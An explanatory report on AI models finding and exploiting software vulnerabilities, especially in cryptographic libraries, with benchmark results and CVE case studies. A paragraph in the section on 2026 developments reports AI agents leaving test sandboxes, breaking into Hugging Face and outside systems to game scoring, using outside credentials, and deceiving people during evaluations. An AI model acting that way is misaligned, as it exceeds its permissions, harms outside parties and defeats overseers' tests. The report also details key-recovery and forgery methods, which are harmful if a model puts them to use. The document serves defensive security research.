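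AddressSanitizer doesn't detect logic errors. A login function that admits someone without a password still reads and writes only its own memory. Carlini and colleagues say they have no near-perfect way to validate such bugs, although they report that Mythos Preview was good at distinguishing what code was meant to do from what it did, and that it also found weaknesses in cryptographic libraries. Most of the cryptographic mistakes described so far are logic errors. AddressSanitizer would not detect Dilithium's repeated masks, CIRCL's missing range check or a comparison that covers only half of the ciphertext. Someone who knows the scheme therefore has to read each bug report, or the agent needs another automatic check.

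Smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, show how much it helps to have a good check on whether an attack worked. Almost all the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's work on them were logic errors, but it is easy to check in a simulation whether the attacker ended up with more money. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, gave models 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. Cryptography has similar checks for complete attacks. If an agent produces a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed, any verifier can confirm that the signature is valid. It is harder to confirm a bug that might contribute to a forgery but that nobody has yet used to produce one.

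*Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) tested how well models find logic errors. It used 21 known bugs, nine from the database program SQLite and the rest from libraries that handle images and compressed files. The model received the code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any input gave different results in the faulty and corrected versions. The researchers scored the inputs only after the run ended, so the model could not use the scores as a guide.

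The researchers compared four methods. In code review, an agent reads the code and tests its guesses. In informal proofs, the model tries to argue that the code is correct. The other two were fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which values lead where. The team ran each method with the source code alone, and again with a statement of the rule that the bug broke. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview:

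| Method | Code only | Code and the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Giving the model the rule made a large difference, which is encouraging for post-quantum code because its rules are in published standards. Someone checking an ML-KEM library can give the model FIPS 203, which includes the range check for public keys. But the researchers told the model exactly which rule the code broke, whereas a standard contains many rules and a library may break only one. Standards also don't cover what a compiler will do to the code.

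The scoring method can also be adapted to cryptography. A program whose bug is still unknown has no corrected version to compare it with, but a second ML-KEM library can be used instead, because both libraries should recover the same shared key from the same private key and ciphertext. This is differential testing with an agent choosing the inputs. It works less well for ML-DSA, whose signatures are randomised by default.

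An agent can also write its own checks. In earlier work at Anthropic, an agent wrote tests for properties that Python code should have, such as returning the original file when it unpacks a packed one. A program can run each test on many inputs. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs in popular packages such as NumPy and Pandas. The researchers reviewed each one by hand, because a test based on a mistaken property will fail on correct code.

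Newer models do better at code review without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of this. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that were public by the end of 2024. But memory can't explain the whole result, because Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled, compared with ten of the other twelve.

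The same methods also found new flaws. One was in Caliptra, a chip component that computers rely on to check their firmware. The flaw could let Caliptra run firmware it had not verified, which is also what an attacker would seek by forging a signature.

### What the April tests measured

Carlini and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn known vulnerabilities in Firefox into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and Mozilla had already fixed them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the processor in another 29 attempts.

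Critics objected to how Anthropic presented this test. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the target was the JavaScript engine on its own, without the sandbox that confines it in a real browser, and that Opus 4.6 had supplied the crashes. The test therefore measured how well a model writes exploits, not whether it can find bugs or take over a browser. The total also depended heavily on two easy bugs. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in only 4.4% of attempts once the researchers removed those two, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of that part of the model's system card (the safety report published with it). The gap between the models was still real, since Mythos Preview made at least partial progress in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6.

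Another test covered far more software, using projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source code. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand of these projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. More than nine in ten runs produced no crash, which could mean that the code was sound or that one run was not enough.

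Anthropic also hired security professionals to check reports before sending them to maintainers. In 89% of 198 reports, they gave the bug the same severity as the model had, and in 98% their rating was within one level of the model's. But they mostly saw reports that the model had already rated as serious and that had passed earlier screening. The figures are good evidence that such reports deserve attention, but they don't measure how many serious bugs the model overlooked or underrated.

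The searches were cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings besides the TCP bug. The run that found the TCP bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000. One of the bugs they found had gone undetected through 16 years of fuzzing and human review. Triggering it requires a single video frame divided into 65,536 slices, whereas ordinary video uses a handful per frame.

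Mythos Preview could not always turn the bugs it found into attacks. In several thousand scans of Linux, it found memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not get past Linux's defences to exploit any of them. It did better when the attacker already had an account on the machine. Given 100 known Linux vulnerabilities, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

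Mythos has also used published fixes as a starting point for building exploits. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos built eight exploits from 21 recently fixed bugs in the core of Windows, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours, and another eight from 18 Firefox patches.

### From April to December 2026

The older benchmarks soon became too easy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored so close to the maximum on several tests that the results did not show Mythos Preview's large lead in writing exploits. Two harder benchmarks appeared in the spring. Both require a working exploit, not just a proof of concept, which shows only that an attacker can reach the bug.

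ExploitBench uses 41 fixed bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable program and the patch, and automatic checks grade its exploit on 16 abilities. The harder checks rerun the exploit with the program's memory arranged differently, so that a model can't succeed with a memorised address. ExploitGym uses 898 fixed bugs in V8, Linux and many other open-source projects. The model has to run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret string, normally within two hours. A second model judges whether the first used the intended bug. Mythos Preview retrieved the string 226 times but used the intended bug in only 157 of them.

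Newer models have overtaken those results. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. That benchmark can therefore no longer separate the best models. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work and offers only to approved customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives its ExploitGym score, and Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* gives its results on Linux. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with undiscovered flaws, and published its scores in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

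| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview: full code execution on 21 of 41 bugs | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 (17.5%) | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% |
| Working exploits for Linux | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 |
| Irregular's hard challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% |

The Linux row is the fairest comparison, because OpenAI gave both models the same search tool. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for 948 of them, including 588 that were previously unknown. Each exploit gives someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. The ExploitGym row is a less reliable comparison, because different companies ran the models and scores can rise with the time and computing power a model gets. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's "elite" challenges.

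Anthropic's models improved less evenly. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as writing exploits, according to its system card. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, together with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Anthropic tested whether models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). These scores are close to the maximum, and models may remember some published bugs.

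OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates Astra "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale for cybersecurity risk. It also ranks Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol as the most capable models OpenAI has released for cybersecurity tasks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on whole networks. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

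AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The models started without login details and had to recover an administrator's password hash. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 complete runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

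The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a misconfigured router allowed the models to pose as machines inside it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. How the models worked is more relevant to cryptographic software than the break-in itself. They formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, designed experiments and built their own tools, and some of this work drew on cryptography.

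Models also entered real systems during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Clubic reports that they were looking for the answers to the test, but METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the test awarded points. In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to deceive real people during one of its own evaluations, according to RANE's *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026). By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four more cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had accidentally left them connected to the internet. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from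 misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the later Mythos 5.2.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers, where no company can monitor its use, and easily remove its safeguards. AISI found that such models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on security tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed models and cost much less to run.

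If that gap had stayed the same, open-weight models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Open-weight models may catch up sooner at finding bugs than at exploiting them. Axios reported in June that some were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos. According to Fakti.bg, AISI thinks open-weight models could match the Zero Energy result in 2027.

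### What carries over to cryptographic code

The results apply most directly to the C code that parses keys, certificates and messages, because memory errors there can be detected in the same way as in FFmpeg or OpenBSD. Rust and Go prevent most of these errors, but not all. Rust lets programmers switch off its protections in marked sections, and Mythos Preview found a memory error of this kind in a program that runs virtual machines, written in a memory-safe language.

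The 21 logic bugs are the closest comparison for the arithmetic in the core code, but none of them came from a cryptographic library. An agent reviewing ML-DSA code would need to know the rules for masks well enough to spot a mistake like Dilithium's.

To find a timing leak, the agent would need to examine the compiled program or measure how long it takes to run, because neither a crash detector nor a comparison of outputs can detect one. The tool that found the division in RustCrypto's ML-DSA code examined the compiled program automatically, and an agent could run such a tool as its correctness check. It would have to repeat the check for each compiler and setting that users rely on, since leaks like the one PQShield found in Kyber depend on both.

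If a model finds no vulnerabilities in a library, the library could still contain some that a newer model would find. According to pancake, the version of Firefox that Mozilla released on 21 April 2026 contained fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos had found. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more that Mozilla rated as high severity, and a Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1. Some of these later bugs may be in code written since April. Tests based on known vulnerabilities can't measure how many remain, because they include only bugs that somebody has already found.

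The exploit benchmarks also leave out the attacks that matter most in cryptography. ExploitBench and ExploitGym reward a model for running its own code on the target. A model that worked out a server's private key from its signatures, without running code on the server, would get no credit.

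## What models have found in cryptographic libraries

Release notes and CVE entries record the flaws that AI-assisted searches have found in cryptographic libraries. They usually credit whoever reported a flaw, but often omit whether that person used a model, or which one. The clearest cases are in wolfSSL, whose developers confirmed Claude Mythos Preview's findings, and OpenSSL, which the security company AISLE searched with its own AI system. Most of the flaws are in code that handles certificates and messages. A few affect post-quantum code, including two in the core of an ML-KEM library.

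### wolfSSL 5.9.1

On 8 April 2026 wolfSSL released version 5.9.1 of its library, which fixed 22 CVEs. The company credits Mythos Preview with finding eight of them. It was already running fuzzers, static analysers (tools that examine code without running it) and its own AI tools on roughly two million lines of code. It was also spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models. All of this testing had missed the eight flaws. wolfSSL had little reason to exaggerate the abilities of a tool that exposed its mistakes, but it doesn't say how thoroughly the other models had searched the same code.

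*wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the release notes with their credits. The notes credit seven flaws to the security firm Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", and an eighth to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Claude may have found more than these eight, since Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities that its models have found (Anthropic, 2026) includes 11 of the 22. Of the additional three, one is missing from Solar Designer's copy of the notes, and the other two are credited to researchers at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology, who presumably found them independently.

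Four of the 11 are memory errors. The other seven are logic errors, which a crash detector would miss. For example, wolfSSL's code for ECCSI, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, did not check that the two numbers in a signature were greater than zero. Anyone could forge a signature on any message by setting both to zero. Java's elliptic-curve code had a similar flaw in 2022.

Another flaw was in a certificate-checking function that wolfSSL provides for programs originally written for OpenSSL. The function could skip checking the signature on a website's certificate if an attacker placed an ordinary certificate above it in the chain. Someone with a free certificate for their own website could therefore forge one for any other domain. wolfSSL's own TLS code does not use this function, so only programs that called it directly were at risk.

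A third flaw affected encrypted messages that carry a 16-byte tag to reveal tampering. wolfSSL accepted a one-byte tag, which an attacker has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing on each try.

All three mistakes break rules that are easy to state, such as "reject zero" or "require the full tag". In Anthropic's tests, models were far better at finding logic errors when they knew the rule, and most experienced programmers know these rules. None of the 11 flaws was in post-quantum arithmetic.

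### A critical flaw that involves ML-DSA indirectly

Carlini found CVE-2026-5194, the only vulnerability in the release that wolfSSL rated critical. A certificate authority signs a hash of the certificate, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. wolfSSL did not check that the hash was long enough for the type of key, and it skipped a check on the hash function's identifier.

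A short digest is dangerous because many certificates share it. With a 256-bit digest, nobody can feasibly find a second certificate that has the same one. If a verifier accepted a 16-bit digest, there would be only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker could keep altering a forged certificate until its digest matched one with a valid signature.

The release notes list ML-DSA among the affected signature algorithms, along with ECDSA (the most common elliptic-curve type), DSA, Ed25519 and Ed448. OSV's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the flaw more narrowly, as one that weakens ECDSA certificate verification, and only in wolfSSL builds that also have EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) or ML-DSA switched on. The company's wolfSSL release post matches this description.

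The two descriptions are compatible if wolfSSL added the missing checks for every algorithm on the longer list and if an attacker could do serious damage only with ECDSA certificates. The release notes advise users to update if they verify certificates with a build that combines elliptic curves with EdDSA or ML-DSA. According to OSV, the flaw dates to version 3.12.0, years before wolfSSL supported ML-DSA, so it can't have started in ML-DSA code.

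CVE-2026-5194 is therefore a flaw in the surrounding code, not a way to forge ML-DSA signatures. It still shows that the move to post-quantum cryptography can expose older code to attack. A company that switched on ML-DSA to prepare for quantum computers could have made its existing ECDSA certificates easier to forge.

Anthropic and wolfSSL also describe the danger differently. Anthropic's ledger lists the flaw as "Universal ECDSA certificate forgery for arbitrary hosts", while the CVE entry describes reduced security if the attacker knows the certificate authority's public key. That condition offers little protection because such keys are normally public. The severity score of 9.3 out of 10 fits Anthropic's description better.

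### Two incomplete comparisons in ML-KEM

wolfSSL followed with version 5.9.2 in June 2026, which fixed another 32 CVEs. wolfSSL linked the number to a trend of "AI-driven CVE reporting", but noted that fewer of the flaws were high or critical than in April. fox (2026), in *CVS commit*, reproduces the notes for this release. They credit Carlini with six flaws and two other people connected with Anthropic with one each.

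Two of the 32 flaws were in the final check of ML-KEM decapsulation, the comparison that determines whether Alice's program outputs the substitute key.

Carlini reported the first flaw, CVE-2026-6330. In the fast version of the code for 64-bit ARM processors, the check compared only half of the ciphertext. wolfSSL's *ML-KEM ARM64 NEON ciphertext comparison only compares half of the input* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 6.3 out of 10. No model appears in the entry, and the flaw isn't in the published part of Anthropic's ledger. A model probably helped, because Carlini was leading Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview at the time, but there is no public confirmation.

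A developer known as 007bsd reported the second, CVE-2026-10097, in the fast version for Intel-type processors. wolfSSL's *ML-KEM-1024 x64 AVX2 incomplete cipher text comparison enables IND-CCA2 break* (2026) explains that the check covered only the first 1,536 of the 1,568 bytes in an ML-KEM-1024 ciphertext. The 32 unchecked bytes would exactly fill one of the processor's AVX2 registers, so the loop may have stopped one step early.

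Those 32 bytes are enough to reveal the private key. The last part of an ML-KEM-1024 ciphertext consists of 256 five-bit numbers, each carrying one of the secret bits. The unchecked bytes contain the last 51 of these numbers. An attacker encrypts honestly and then slightly changes one of the 51. If Alice decodes the same bit, her re-encrypted ciphertext matches in every byte the program compares, and she uses the real key. If the bit changes, the re-encrypted ciphertext is completely different, and she uses the substitute key. The attacker can tell which key she used, and so learns something about the private key, as Bob did when he sent different numbers and watched for the bit to change.

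A proof of concept recovered a complete private key with about 350 altered ciphertexts, without measuring running times, and succeeded about 98% of the time. This is a public case of a key-revealing flaw in the core code of a deployed ML-KEM library, but the CVE entry doesn't list a model as the finder. None of the other finds described here is a key-revealing flaw in ML-DSA code.

The attack works only if Alice reuses her private key. A TLS connection normally uses a fresh ML-KEM key, and most web traffic uses ML-KEM-768 instead of ML-KEM-1024, so ordinary browsing was at little risk. A device that stores one ML-KEM-1024 key and decrypts many messages with it would be more exposed.

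wolfSSL's ratings don't quite fit together. The CVE entry for the Intel flaw gives a score of 8.3, which counts as high, but the release notes call it medium. The ARM flaw scored lower even though it left far more of the ciphertext unchecked. This probably reflects the lack of a published attack, since an attacker who can alter half of the ciphertext would seem to have at least as much freedom as one who can alter the last 32 bytes.

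Both flaws were still present in version 5.9.1, which fixed the eight vulnerabilities Mythos had found and enabled ML-KEM by default. wolfSSL reserved a CVE number for the ARM flaw on 15 April and for the Intel flaw on 29 May, more than six weeks later. The mistakes were in two versions of the same function, so a person or model that had just found the first would have had good reason to check the second.

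Tests with honest ciphertexts could not have caught either mistake. Flipping a random bit and checking that the key changes would have been a better test, but only about one flip in 49 would have landed in the last 32 bytes of an ML-KEM-1024 ciphertext. Changing every byte in turn would cover the whole ciphertext.

### A key-share bug and its incomplete fix

In a hybrid TLS key exchange, the server's key share contains both an elliptic-curve point and an ML-KEM ciphertext. For P-256 with ML-KEM-512, the share must be at least 768 bytes long. A malicious server could send only ten bytes and corrupt a wolfSSL client's memory.

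According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5460* (2026), an inner function detected the error and freed the memory that held the client's ML-KEM key. The calling function then tried to erase the key by writing zeros to that memory, which the program might already have been using for something else. The entry gives the flaw a severity of 6.3 and records no direct risk to secret data. The release notes credit Calvin Young and Enoch Chow, from two different companies, and don't mention AI.

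wolfSSL fixed the bug in version 5.9.1, but missed a case. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7531* (2026), a truncated key share could still make the client use freed memory. This second flaw had a severity of only 2.3, and wolfSSL fixed it in version 5.9.2. The notes credit Thai Duong, with the affiliation "Calif.io / Anthropic", but do not name a model.

Agents are well suited to finding incomplete fixes. The published fix shows where to look, the old report shows what kind of input to try, and AddressSanitizer stops the program if it touches freed memory. None of this requires understanding ML-KEM. No such clues pointed to the comparison flaws, because the program didn't crash or give honest users a wrong answer.

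### OpenSSL

AISLE's system began searching OpenSSL in August 2025. Tomáš Mráz, chief technical officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, confirmed that AISLE had reported all twelve vulnerabilities OpenSSL published on 27 January 2026. OpenSSL used the system's proposed fixes for five of them. The system caught six more bugs before they appeared in any release. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE as saying it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025, and agrees with the company that this is successful AI security research.

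OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* rates one of the twelve flaws as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. It credits AISLE's researchers by name but does not mention their AI system, so the evidence that the system found the flaws comes from AISLE itself. It also credits a researcher from another company for the moderate flaw.

The high-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, was in code that reads CMS, a format for signed and encrypted messages. OpenSSL copied a value from the message into a fixed amount of memory without checking the value's length. An attacker could overwrite nearby memory, crash the program and possibly run code on the machine. OpenSSL copied the value before checking whether the message was authentic, so the attacker needed no key.

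CVE-2025-15469 was a flaw in how the "openssl dgst" command signed files with ML-DSA, not in the scheme or its core code. OpenSSL's version of ML-DSA needs the whole message at once, so the command loads the file into memory, with a limit of 16 MB. If the file was larger, the command signed only the first 16 MB and reported success.

Suppose a company used the OpenSSL command to sign a 20 MB device update. The signature would not cover the last 4 MB, so an attacker could replace that part, and anyone who checked the update with the same command would still see a valid signature. A program that checked it through OpenSSL's library would use the entire file and reject the signature, even for the original update. This mismatch makes the flaw easier to notice and limits the danger to people who both sign and verify with the command. OpenSSL rated the flaw as low severity.

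The flaw did affect post-quantum signature algorithms, as AISLE's summary says, but the same command also truncated files for Ed25519 and Ed448, which are elliptic-curve schemes. The flaw is therefore better evidence that models can find mistakes in the code around ML-DSA than that they can find them in its arithmetic.

OpenSSL notes that none of the twelve flaws affects its FIPS modules, which are packaged separately and contain government-approved algorithms. But one flaw was in core code, for an encryption method called OCB. When a program called the low-level functions directly on certain processors, the last 1 to 15 bytes of a message could remain unencrypted. AISLE's system therefore found a logic error in cryptographic code, although in an older method that TLS does not use.

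In April 2026 OpenSSL fixed seven more vulnerabilities. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE's system found five of them, all of low severity. Anthropic independently reported one of the five, an error that could make code for the AES cipher read past the end of its memory. OpenSSL rated it low severity, but the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.1, or critical.

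Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder, points out that his company reported the AES flaw 63 days before Anthropic did. He argues that a system built around several models and security expertise matters more than the most capable model. His company sells such a system, and the reporting dates don't show which company's system was faster, because Anthropic may have started searching this code later. Still, the two companies reported the same flaw about two months apart, so an attacker and a defender could also find the same flaw within a similar period.

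### Finds in other libraries

Mythos Preview found a memory error in the ML-DSA code of libgcrypt, the cryptographic library used by the encryption program GnuPG. ML-DSA lets the signer add a context string of up to 255 bytes, for example to state what the signature is for. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSPVGEYA · gpg/libgcrypt* explains that libgcrypt copied this string into a 257-byte array without checking its length. A string too long for the array would overwrite the memory next to it.

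The reference program that libgcrypt had adapted contained a length check, but the compiler leaves it out when a certain setting is on, and libgcrypt turned that setting on. Someone who read only the copied line could easily think the code was safe. To see the mistake, a reviewer had to connect the check in one file with the setting in another.

CVE-2026-41990 is a flaw in the input handling around ML-DSA's arithmetic. Claude rated it as high and the maintainer rated it as medium. OSV's *CVE-2026-41990* (2026) gives it a score of 4.0 and says that the data written past the array does not come from an attacker. Applications normally choose their own context strings, which supports the lower rating. Nothing in the entry suggests that the flaw reveals a private key.

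Anthropic's ledger also contains flaws in three other cryptographic libraries, all in the code surrounding the cryptography. In Botan, a C++ library, a mistake let an attacker bypass certificate checks completely. NSS, which Mozilla develops for Firefox, reserved space for 22 TLS extensions although 23 were possible, so the last one overflowed. Claude also found another memory error in OpenSSL's message-handling code.

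By 2 November 2026, the ledger had no published entries for LibOQS, mlkem-native, libcrux, AWS-LC, BoringSSL or the Go standard library. This is weak evidence that they are free of flaws, because some of the unpublished entries could concern these libraries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects by then, but it publishes the details only after a disclosure period. Until then, the ledger shows a hash of each finding, some dates and, once Anthropic has reported the finding, severity ratings, but not the project or the type of flaw. The hash lets others check later that Anthropic did not change its account. The ledger also doesn't list projects in which Claude searched and found nothing, so it can't be used to compare the libraries' security.

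### Debugging new ML-DSA code

*Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* describes an easier task. In 2025 Filippo Valsorda, a professional maintainer of the Go programming language, spent four days writing an ML-DSA implementation for Go's standard library. When the code did not work, he gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, a model now several generations old. The bugs could not have been in the model's training data, because Valsorda had only just written the code.

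In the first trial, the program rejected every valid signature because its verification code extracted the high parts of coefficients twice. ML-DSA hashes these high parts to obtain the challenge. Valsorda had written one function that extracted the high parts and encoded them for hashing. This was correct for signing, but the verification code had already extracted the high parts before it called the function. In ML-DSA-44, a coefficient of 1,000,000 has a high part of 5, since 1,000,000 divided by 190,464 is about 5.25. Extracting the high part of 5 gives 0, so the verifier hashed the wrong numbers.

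Claude identified the mistake as soon as it had read the code. It confirmed its guess with a small test that repeated half of the verification, then wrote a fix and ran the tests. This took a few minutes, after Valsorda had spent half an hour trying without success. He discarded the fix and rewrote the function more clearly.

For the second and third trials, Valsorda restored an earlier version with two bugs that he had already fixed. The first made signing run forever because he had miscalculated the values of 1 and −1 in Montgomery form. ML-DSA programs often use this form, which stores each number multiplied by a constant, to speed up reduction. With a constant of 2³², for example, they store 1 as 4,193,792. Claude printed intermediate results and traced the wrong values to their source, much as Valsorda had, but in less than the hour or two he had needed.

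Claude stopped after fixing the constants, although the tests still failed, so Valsorda started a new session for the remaining bug. One value in the signature was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes. Valsorda had found this bug easier to spot than the wrong constants, because only the first four bytes of the signature were correct. Claude took longer this time and followed a couple of false leads, but found the bug. Valsorda suspects that the long, random-looking test output made the task harder for the model.

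The failing tests made all three tasks easier than an audit. Claude started with a known bug, its symptoms and the folder to search, and could run the tests to check a fix. In the first trial, Valsorda had also told it that one intermediate value differed between signing and verification. An auditor usually starts with code that passes all its tests, and can't know whether any bugs remain.

The bugs also made the code unusable, because it rejected every signature or never finished signing, so they could not have reached users. Attackers look for bugs that leave the code apparently working, such as a repeated mask or an incomplete comparison, which can remain in a library for years. Three successes in three attempts is a good result for a debugging assistant, but it does not measure how often a model would find a hidden vulnerability in finished ML-DSA code.

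Valsorda did not have to trust Claude's fixes, because he only needed to know where each bug was and could then check it himself. Anthropic had given him a free subscription for a few months, which he disclosed, but had not asked him to write about it.

### Timing leaks

*AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025) announced the first three OpenSSL vulnerabilities found by AISLE's AI system. According to Fort's later post, one was a moderate-severity timing leak in the code for SM2, a Chinese elliptic-curve standard, on 64-bit ARM processors. Timing leaks give an agent neither a crash nor a wrong answer to detect, so this result shows that AI-based search can find flaws without those signals in a widely used library, although the code was not post-quantum.

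The notes for version 5.9.0 of wolfSSL describe another leak in elliptic-curve code. Wind Wong found that a compiler had inserted a multiplication routine whose running time depends on the numbers it multiplies. The notes don't mention AI. None of the CVEs published in Anthropic's ledger by 2 November was a timing leak. Claude may miss such leaks, Anthropic may look mainly for other flaws, or the relevant findings may still be unpublished.

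*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) asked models to recover the originals of 4,509 encrypted texts, but did not ask them to find timing leaks in code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted 98% of the texts in which each letter had moved three places along the alphabet. The six models without extended reasoning all scored zero on AES and RSA when they received no worked examples.

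The RSA texts used the number 3,233 (53 times 61), which is small enough to factor by hand. The models failed because they had to work from the prompt alone, without running a program. An agent that can write and run code would break this version of RSA easily, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### The finds by layer

All the AI-credited finds described so far are flaws in the software rather than in the schemes it implements. Anthropic describes Claude's finds in cryptographic libraries as programming errors, in contrast to Claude's later attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that nobody has deployed. The table includes the main finds and, for comparison, two wolfSSL flaws with no mention of AI in their records.

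| Layer | Flaw | Severity | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core code, post-quantum | wolfSSL: ML-KEM check compares half of the ciphertext on ARM (CVE-2026-6330) | Medium | Carlini of Anthropic, no model named |
| Core code, post-quantum | wolfSSL: ML-KEM-1024 check omits 32 bytes on Intel-type processors and reveals the key (CVE-2026-10097) | High in the CVE entry, medium in the release notes | 007bsd, no AI named |
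| Core code, post-quantum | Go: three bugs in unfinished ML-DSA code | Not vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.1, with Valsorda |
| Core code, older schemes | wolfSSL: ECCSI accepts signatures of zeros (CVE-2026-5466) | High | Calif.io with Claude |
| Core code, older schemes | OpenSSL: timing leak in SM2 | Moderate | AISLE's system |
| Core code, older schemes | OpenSSL: OCB leaves final bytes unencrypted (CVE-2025-69418) | Low | AISLE's system |
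| Surrounding code, post-quantum | libgcrypt: overlong ML-DSA context string overwrites memory (CVE-2026-41990) | Medium | Mythos Preview |
| Surrounding code, post-quantum | OpenSSL: command signs only the first 16 MB, also with Ed25519 and Ed448 (CVE-2025-15469) | Low | AISLE's system |
| Surrounding code, post-quantum | wolfSSL: short key share corrupts memory (CVE-2026-5460) | Medium | Young and Chow, no AI named |
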